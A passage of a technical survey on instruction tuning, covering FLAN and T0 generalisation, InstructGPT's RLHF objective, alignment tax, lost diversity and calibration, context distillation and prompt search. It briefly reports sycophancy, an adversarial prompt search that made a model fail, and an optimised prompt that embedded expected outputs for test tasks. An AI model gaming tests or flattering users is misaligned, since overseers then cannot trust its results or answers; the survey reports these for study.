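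They tested three families of models. Flan-T5 is T5 tuned on an enlarged FLAN collection, T0++ is the version of T0 trained on 55 datasets, and Alpaca is Meta's LLaMA tuned on instructions that another model had largely written. The scores are average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Seen instructions | Unseen instructions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
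| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average loss is 3.8 points. Sun and colleagues themselves report an average loss of over five points, and elsewhere 6.9 for the larger Flan-T5, but neither figure matches these detailed results.

The averages combine very different cases. On MMLU most models lost less than a point, probably because there are few ways to ask for a choice between A, B, C and D. On BIG-bench tasks with several categories, the two Alpaca models lost 14 and 16 points. Results also varied more from one instruction to another when the instructions were unseen. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation between instructions rose from 2.1 points to 5.2, while for T0++ it rose only from 2.3 to 2.8. The smaller rise for T0++ is consistent with BigScience's varied templates having helped,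 but the models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

In a further test on seven BIG-bench datasets, the researchers gave the larger Flan-T5 an instruction from its training data that belonged to a completely different task but called for the same form of answer. On average, the model did better with this wrong instruction than with a correct one it had never seen. This suggests that it used familiar wording as a cue for the kind of reply to give and worked out much of the task from the question itself.

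The performance gap between seen and unseen instructions did not appear to shrink as Flan-T5 models grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, though the study included no models above 13 billion. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced the gap slightly. The researchers used log-likelihood scoring, which can exaggerate sensitivity to wording and may have contributed to the gap. But Sun and colleagues report that matching the model's written answer gave the same accuracy in most cases.

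### What a collection of datasets teaches

FLAN's results give a reason to add more types of task, but this method can only add tasks that someone has already labelled, and those tend to be easy to grade. BigScience left out computer code, languages other than English and anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine. FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence, and its training answers were limited to 256 tokens.

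A model trained this way also picks up the style of the answers in its datasets. T0++ answered "yes" both when asked whether the earth is flat and when asked whether vaccines cause autism. Sanh and colleagues listed these replies as examples of bias. The replies also share the form of many answers in the training data, a single word with no reasons or expression of doubt. A program can easily score such replies, but they are of little use to someone who wants an explanation or a letter. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of the next section, was trained using more open-ended requests like these and people's preferences between replies.

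Sadrieh (2026) describes two lines of work that have since replaced hand-written templates, because writing them does not scale. In one, covered in a later section, a language model paraphrases the instructions for a fixed set of tasks. In the other, a model writes both new instructions and their responses, so the collection can grow to cover more kinds of task and harder ones. This removes the need for labelled datasets, which was a bottleneck for FLAN and T0, but the data then depend on what the writing model can do. This account covers published research, and commercial laboratories may use different mixtures. Choi notes that people who adapt a model to one particular task still commonly train it with a single fixed instruction.

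Sadrieh also concludes from earlier studies that standard instruction tuning raises average scores but does little to reduce sensitivity to wording. One experiment he cites, by Sun and colleagues, shows only that tuned models do worse on unfamiliar instructions. It did not test the base models, which may have been even more sensitive. Qin and colleagues' comparison of tuned models with their base models suggests that they were.

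## InstructGPT: learning from human preferences

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, an online service that customers send requests to. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company used those requests, and people's judgements of the responses, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

About 46% of the customers' requests were for a piece of writing and 11% were for brainstorming. Under 4% were for classification, the kind of task that makes up much of FLAN's and T0's training data. A program can't grade a story by matching it to a reference answer, so the training relied on people to judge which of several responses were better.

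### The three training steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They supplied the human part of the data:

| Step | Training prompts | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | a written response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,000 | a ranking of several responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | nothing |

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. For the first version, the contractors had to write prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

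The first step was ordinary SFT on the contractors' responses. For the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, most of them written by the models from the first step. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict which response in each pair the contractor preferred. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

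loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ stands for the weights of the reward model.
- x is the prompt, y_w the response the contractor preferred and y_l the other one.
- r(x, y) is the score, a single number, that the reward model gives to response y.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first response.
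- E is the average over the comparisons, and the fraction in front keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating.

If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, σ is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores one point lower, σ is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the researchers shifted the scale so that the contractors' own responses averaged zero.

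Disagreement between contractors limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Two contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings it had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

In the third step, the language model wrote a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. This happened 256,000 times, or about eight times per prompt. The training maximized

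objective(φ) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E_pretrain[log π_RL(x)]

Here φ stands for the weights of the language model, π_RL(y | x) is the probability this model gives to response y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability given to the same response by the supervised model that training started from. The first average is over prompts and the model's responses to them.

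The term with β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, multiplied by β. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. The researchers set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty light. A response that has become 100 times as probable as it was under the starting model loses only 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 points of reward.

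In the last term, x is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and the term is higher when the model still predicts that passage well. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight. It was 27.8 for the models that OpenAI called InstructGPT, and zero for a variant that left this term out.

### What people preferred

Contractors compared responses to prompts from customers whose requests had not gone into the training. All the models in this table have 175 billion parameters:

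| InstructGPT compared with | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, given the bare request | 85% |
| GPT-3, with solved examples in front of the request | 71% |
| GPT-3, tuned on FLAN's datasets | 78% |
| GPT-3, tuned on T0's datasets | 79% |

The margins of error are 3 or 4 points. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave much the same result.

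The examples in the second row came from a contest between two of the researchers. Each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the text that led to the highest reward model score won. GPT-3 with this text did about as well as GPT-3 tuned on roughly a million examples from FLAN or T0. This supports Ouyang and colleagues' view that academic datasets leave out much of what customers want.

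In the result that drew the most attention, people preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. The published chart compares both with the large supervised model, and the small InstructGPT won more often than GPT-3 did.

This is good evidence that the training made the model easier to prompt. A customer could type a plain request and usually get a better response than GPT-3 gave with a specially written prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote more requests for stories, much as the model in the tungsten example wrote more worksheet questions. InstructGPT wrote the story, although over 96% of its training data was in English. (The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the point.)

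Contractors' preference for the small InstructGPT over the large GPT-3 is not evidence that the small model was more able. With solved examples in the prompt, the small InstructGPT got 56% on HellaSwag and the large GPT-3 got 79%. On DROP, whose questions about a paragraph often require counting or arithmetic, they scored 24 and 35. A contractor can reasonably prefer a mediocre story to a list of requests for stories, even if the model that wrote the list knows more or reasons better.

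The researchers also did not reword the requests to see whether the responses changed. A higher win rate could come from better responses to every wording, or from much better responses to the wordings customers happened to use.

On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, such as summarizing, InstructGPT added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence that it was more truthful in general is weaker. The first version of the paper reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues changed "about twice as often" to "more often" in the conference version and thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that the automatic scoring overstated the gains.

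### Did the training unlock what GPT-3 already had?

OpenAI's January 2022 blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* suggests that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It argues that this training could teach the model little new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of GPT-3's original training.

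The compute figure is right. The paper measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 calculations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the supervised model took 4.9, and the final InstructGPT took 60, so the supervised model and InstructGPT together took 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3.

But 2% of a very large training run is still a lot of training. For a fixed amount of text, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so 60 petaflop/s-days would be enough to train a model of nearly 3 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the smallest InstructGPT, from scratch on GPT-3's training text. We can't tell from the share of compute whether the training taught the model something, because the share doesn't show what the compute was used for.

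A better argument is that people probably supplied too little information to teach GPT-3 much chemistry or French. Even if all 33,000 rankings had covered nine responses each, with ties allowed, together they would fit in less than 100 kilobytes. The 13,000 written responses hold more, but still very little compared with a large part of the web. This argument has a gap too, since a model that practises against a good scoring rule can learn skills that the rule does not describe, as a chess program can from wins and losses. However, InstructGPT's scoring rule was a 6-billion-parameter model trained to predict people's preferences, and it would have been a poor guide to anything the 175-billion-parameter model had not already learned.

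The most direct test is to look for the ability in the model before this training. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what a certain list was for in a short program. GPT-3's published reply was a set of multiple-choice options, but it answered the question in about half of its attempts, so it could do the task at least sometimes. Adding solved examples to GPT-3's prompt also reduced the rate at which people preferred InstructGPT from 85% to 71%. The remaining preference could reflect something the training taught, or only the limits of a single prompt text that took two hours to write and was used for every kind of request. OpenAI's description of GPT-3's abilities as "difficult to elicit" is based on that small effort.

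Evidence from later models mostly favours OpenAI's view. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on single exams changed more. For example, GPT-4's score rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE and fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics. These exams are short, so a handful of questions can cause changes of that size. The comparison also leaves out written answers, because the method of collecting them probably favours a model that follows instructions.

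*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares written answers from versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time in one attempt and the finished reasoning model 93% of the time. Yet the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was right, written pass@16, was between 94% and 97% for every version, including the base. Training made the model far more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve with several tries. This only partly answers the question about GPT-3, because Olmo 3's developers used automatic checks instead of a model of human preferences in the reinforcement learning stage, and because school mathematics is easy for such a model.

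OpenAI's claim is probably right for facts and exam skills, though the share of compute is a weak reason to believe it.

The training also gave the model a habit of hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, and then listed factors and possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. A later section discusses the stronger claim that a thousand examples are enough to bring out a model's abilities.

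### Lower scores on standard benchmarks

Training on customers' requests made GPT-3 worse at some other tasks, a decline the researchers call an alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, and the translation is from French to English.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF without old text | RLHF with old text |
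|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last term of the objective, which mixes in GPT-3's original training text, recovered most of the losses and had little effect on people's preferences. Strengthening the drift penalty instead did not work. In tests on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply reduced the reward.

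The remedy looks much weaker on DROP when the prompt has no solved examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, while InstructGPT scored 13.1 without the old text and 15.2 with it. Most of this loss probably comes from the form of the answers. The model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations also did badly without examples, at 15.8, but with examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3 with examples. DROP scores answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points until examples show it the expected form.

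As of 2026, this kind of training no longer seems bound to lower benchmark scores in general. GPT-4's average exam score did not fall, and Olmo 3's score on school mathematics rose steeply. However, developers now train models on many of the skills that benchmarks test, so these results are weaker evidence about tasks that nobody trained for or measured.

### Less varied output

A model trained on preferences tends to give similar responses when asked the same thing several times. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites Kirk and colleagues' 2024 finding that models trained with RLHF gave less varied responses than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. According to Karouzos and colleagues, variety fell in that study both among responses to the same prompt and across responses to different prompts.

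The RLHF objective gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that 55% of people prefer response A, 45% prefer response B, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly scores A higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2. Ignoring the term for old text, the objective is highest when the model multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.02, the model would write A about 23,000 times for every B. Actual training stops well before this point, but it pushes in this direction. Setting β to 1 would preserve the 55–45 split, but Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated the models highest when β was between 0.01 and 0.02, and poorly when it was 2.

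*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a result of this kind for two outcomes, using the example of a choice between synonyms that people like equally or almost equally. It proposes soft preference learning, which splits the drift penalty into a part that encourages varied output and a part that keeps the model near its starting point, so that trainers can set them separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximizing average reward. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's probability, so that a common outcome no longer gains an advantage merely because the model produces it more often.

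Preference training accounts for only part of the change in how varied a model's responses are, as the copies of Olmo 3 show. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt from each copy, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

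| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before any training on preference data. Its supervised examples came from two other models, while the Instruct version's came from more sources. This suggests that narrow training data can reduce variety as much as the training method does, although the comparison is imperfect because the developers built the Instruct version on top of Think's supervised stage. On a story-writing task, the finished models' stories were more similar in meaning than the base model's, even though they used more varied words.

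Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following format instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. The stories were less varied, but a judging model preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. The loss of variety may matter little to someone who wants one good response, but it matters more to someone who wants twenty ideas, or who samples many answers to a hard problem and keeps the best (see the section on reinforcement learning on checkable answers).

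Users can do little to restore the lost variety after training. Making the Think version answer without reasoning did not restore it, and Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising the temperature did not make up for the loss either. Trainers have more options, but *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one family of changes to the drift penalty that increases variety but reduces alignment. More hopefully, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too varied for a given dataset and others not varied enough, and that further supervised fine-tuning can move either kind towards the target. To use this method, trainers need a dataset with the right amount of variety, and they need to measure variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that most RLHF training loops don't measure it, because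 they score outputs one at a time and each output can look excellent on its own.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. The GPT-4 report is usually cited for the finding that later training worsens calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it and states that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

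A likely reason is that the two kinds of training reward different things. A model trained to predict text does best by matching the true frequencies, since giving 99% to something that happens 70% of the time incurs a heavy penalty. A model trained to maximize reward does best by always choosing the highest-scoring response, however likely it is to be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this on three versions of one Mistral model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

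*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), an earlier study, found instead that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration and that RLHF afterwards added little further harm. The two studies used different models and data, and the 2023 study also found that synthetic training data with a poor spread did more harm. As with variety, the choice of supervised examples seems to matter as much as the use of preferences.

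The simplest remedy predates the GPT-4 report. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so the model evidently still ranked its answers sensibly but gave the top one too much probability. The paper warns that heavier training might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't undo.

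Several newer papers propose other ways to improve calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model again, explicitly for calibration. On a Llama model trained with DPO, this gave a lower calibration error than adjusting the temperature. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's confidence in its tokens as a reward, and reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing its weights.

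Remedies exist, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) argues that standard training still makes calibration worse because developers generally don't measure it. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better policy. The paper adds that RLHF can make a model shift its confidence to agree with the user, a problem called sycophancy that a later section covers.

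Overconfidence also makes a model more sensitive to wording where the base model was undecided, and less sensitive where it was already fairly sure. If a temperature of 2.5 undoes the effect of RLHF, the training acted roughly like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4. Suppose that a base model gives an answer a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another, and only one other answer is possible. At a temperature of 0.4 these probabilities become 73% and 27%, so the gap between the wordings grows from 20 points to 47. If the base model instead gives the answer 95% and 85%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 1.

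This may partly explain why studies disagree about whether such training reduces prompt sensitivity. Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in nearly all the tuned models they compared with base models, but *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the RLHF-trained chat version of Llama 2 varied more between paraphrases of a question than the base version. The two studies used different measures. The second compared the answers a model samples under each paraphrase, a measure that would show sharpening most clearly on questions where the base model was uncertain.

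## Context distillation: training a good prompt into the model

The text that won OpenAI's prompt-writing contest helped GPT-3 follow instructions, but it had to precede every request. A long prompt requires extra computation each time the model runs and fills part of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Context distillation trains a model to respond without the prompt roughly as it would with the prompt.

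### The teacher and the student

The method starts with two copies of one model. The teacher sees the prompt followed by some text, and the student sees the text alone. Training changes only the student, moving its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method at Anthropic with this loss:

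L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

C is the prompt, X is the text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the student with weights θ. D_KL is the KL divergence, which also served as InstructGPT's drift penalty. For one next token, it is

Σ p₀(v | C, x) × log[p₀(v | C, x) / p_θ(v | x)], summed over every possible token v,

where x is the text so far. It is zero when the two copies agree.

The invented tungsten case can serve for one training step, with the three solved lines as C and the bare question as x:

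1. The software runs the teacher on the solved lines and the question. The teacher gives W a probability of 93%, which leaves 7% for everything else.
2. It runs the student on the bare question. The student gives W 9.5%.
3. It computes the divergence, 0.93 × log(0.93/0.095) + 0.07 × log(0.07/0.905), or about 1.94.
4. It nudges the student's weights in the direction that lowers this number. By the time the student gives W 20%, the divergence is down to 1.26.

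Nobody has to supply the right answer, because the student learns to match the teacher. If the teacher's most likely answer were "Tu", the student would learn "Tu". Apart from the choice of practice texts, the prompt is the only source of new information, so distilling a prompt that merely clarifies the task is elicitation, while distilling a page of facts new to the model would be teaching.

Fine-tuning a model on a prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context, as Askell and colleagues illustrate with counting. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it does not predict that a new text will start with 64.

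### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

The Anthropic prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It was 4,600 words long and took up about four fifths of the models' context window. The researchers put it in front of web text and Stack Exchange questions and answers, and recorded the 50 tokens to which their 52-billion-parameter model gave the highest probabilities at each position. They then trained student models of several sizes to match those probabilities.

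On many of the tests, the students did about as well as models that still had the prompt. The larger students wrote toxic text about as rarely as prompted models of the same size. The students did slightly worse in conversation, where contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Contractors also preferred the full prompt, which had fourteen conversations, to a prompt with only one, by a similar margin. So for these raters, distilling all fourteen conversations worked about as well as keeping one in the prompt, though the differences are small and the evidence is weak.

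On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that spacing and punctuation changed accuracy far more than the prompt did, and that the prompt did not narrow the gap between formats. There is no reason to expect a student trained to copy the prompted model to narrow it either. That would take training the model to answer consistently across different wordings, which a later section covers.

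### Distilling instructions, examples and reasoning

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalized the method. The student can be given a short prompt instead of none, and the teacher can write out its reasoning before answering. When the teacher does this, the student is trained only on the final answer.

In their first experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model had an average Rouge-L score of 43.4 on ten tasks when its prompt described the task and gave examples. Without the prompt, the model had no instructions or examples to follow and scored 9.0. The student distilled from the prompted model scored 34.7 without the prompt, closing three quarters of the gap while using one eleventh as many tokens as the prompted model.

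A student that gets no instructions has to recognize the task from the input, which can make its behaviour harder to change. Snell and colleagues trained a student to associate four tasks with index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number had appeared only with its own task's inputs, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, which means it was mostly ignoring the number. When every number appeared with every kind of input, the scores were 70% and 16%, so the new instructions had replaced the old ones.

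Distillation also made better use of a few solved examples than ordinary fine-tuning did. The task was to turn English questions into database queries, and the figures are the percentage of exact matches:

| | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, examples in the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Student before distillation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Student after distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |

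A likely reason is that the teacher can answer any number of new questions, so four examples yield a much larger training set.

Distillation looks more like teaching in an experiment with addition. A small model had learned to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the steps, and got 93% right that way. Without the steps, it got 0%. A student trained only on the final answers got 95% right without writing out the steps. The same approach improved the 11-billion-parameter model much less, from 1% to 17%.

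### Training on the student's own text

In these experiments, the student learned from text it had not written. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to contexts its training never covered. On-policy context distillation addresses this by training the student on responses it writes itself.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe a version from Microsoft Research. The student answers a question x without the prompt c. The teacher then reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer y, and computes what it would have given as the next token at each position. The loss is

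L(θ) = E[(1/|y|) Σ D_KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t))], summed over positions t,

where π_θ is the student, |y| is the length of its answer and y_<t is the part before position t. The average runs over questions and the student's own answers. The student now comes first in the divergence, which makes it costly to favour a token that the teacher considers unlikely, but cheap to ignore some of the teacher's options. The student therefore tends to settle on the teacher's main choices.

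The researchers distilled two prompts that another project had optimized, one for medical questions and one for judging whether a statement breaks safety rules. Teacher and student were the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the off-policy students learned from the teacher's answers:

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
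| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy training did better in five of the six cases. Each test had 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

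Every student also beat the prompted model it learned from, which is more surprising because Snell and colleagues had treated the teacher's score as a rough upper limit. Ye and colleagues saw the same result in mathematics and games, and suggest that the students gained from practising on questions the prompted model had not seen. In those experiments, they also kept whichever saved version of the student scored best on the test, which inflates the students' scores. The students may also have done better partly because training fixed the form of the replies more reliably than the prompt did. Random guessing on a yes-or-no safety judgement would get about half right, so the smaller Llama's 30.7% suggests that many of its replies were unusable.

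On-policy training also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After distilling the safety prompt into a 3-billion-parameter model, the on-policy student scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than the off-policy one. The teacher had to stay fixed, though. When teacher and student shared the same changing weights, accuracy on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher.

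Some studies use a teacher larger than the student, which makes the effect of the prompt hard to isolate. In *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student translated logic puzzles into formulas for a program to solve. On one dataset, learning on-policy from a 4-billion-parameter teacher with no special prompt raised accuracy from 56.7% to 79.8%. Showing the teacher the correct formulas raised it only a little further, to 83.3%.

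Yu and colleagues then replaced the correct formulas with a few sentences of advice about the student's common mistakes, such as using the symbol for exclusive "or" where the puzzle calls for it. On datasets the student had not trained on, the advice outperformed the correct formulas by 4 to 17 points in seven of eight comparisons, presumably because a rule that holds for every puzzle is easier to apply to new ones than the solution to a single puzzle.

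### Searching for a better prompt instead

Anyone who has a good prompt can also just keep using it, and software can look for a better one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a search that leaves the weights alone:

1. The software picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few training problems.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
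3. A language model reads all this and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, it joins the pool and gets a score on a larger set.

The search favours prompts that do best on at least one problem, even if their average score is lower, because a search that always tried to improve the prompt with the best average so far tended to get stuck.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes above-average attempts more probable. The model was Qwen3 8B, and the scores are percentages:

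| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
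| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark on average, and GRPO used 24,000. Over 90% of GEPA's average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. The starting prompt for the second search in HotpotQA only told the model to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's prompt explained that the query should find documents the first search had missed. The model seems to have misunderstood its task before, and a better prompt should help most in such cases. Changing the weights worked better on AIME, where the task is clear and the problems are hard.

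The comparison between prompts and weights is also confounded, because GEPA received written feedback while GRPO had only a score for each attempt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that richer feedback may help a search whether it changes prompts or weights, and cites another prompt-search study in which GRPO did better on some tasks.

A later test of GEPA fits the idea that it mostly clears up misunderstandings. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a single run of GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Many of the additions to the prompt were about how to present answers, such as giving exact values instead of decimals.

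Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, to find harmless additions to the instructions that would make a model fail. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10% when the instructions included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. In most replies the model had copied the placeholder from the answer format instead of filling it in, so its mathematics may have been as good as before.

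### Alternating between prompts and weights

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, combined the two approaches. They searched for good solved examples to put in the prompt, had the model attempt the training problems, and kept its correct attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on those attempts, with a plain prompt in place of the good one. In some runs, they finished with another prompt search. The fine-tuning step is close to context distillation, except that it discards wrong answers.

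Some combination of prompt search and weight training was best in seven of nine pairings of model and task, though often by only a point or two. Most of the gain came from the prompts. On HotpotQA, a Mistral model went from 17.2% to 33.8% with prompt search alone, 22.9% with weight training alone, and 37.6% with prompt search before and after weight training. Weight training requires the model to get some problems right first. Llama 2 got none right on a flower-classification task with the plain prompt, so there was nothing to train on until it had a better prompt.

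The prompt with the highest score is not always the best one to train with. In *P^2O* (2026), prompts from one model averaged 24.4% on a set of hard problems and prompts from another averaged 16.2%, but training with the lower-scoring prompts produced the better model. *P^2O* proposes that the training result depends on whether the model can absorb the behaviour a prompt brings out.

### Keeping the prompt or training it in

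Distillation frees the context window and lets users type a plain request, but a prompt is easier to check and to move to another model. The prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%, whereas one model's weights can't be used in a model of a different design. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a GEPA prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, and anyone reading it could see that it included exact file paths and expected outputs for particular test tasks. A developer could delete those lines. If the same shortcuts had been distilled into the weights, they would have been much harder to notice, and removing them would have required more training.

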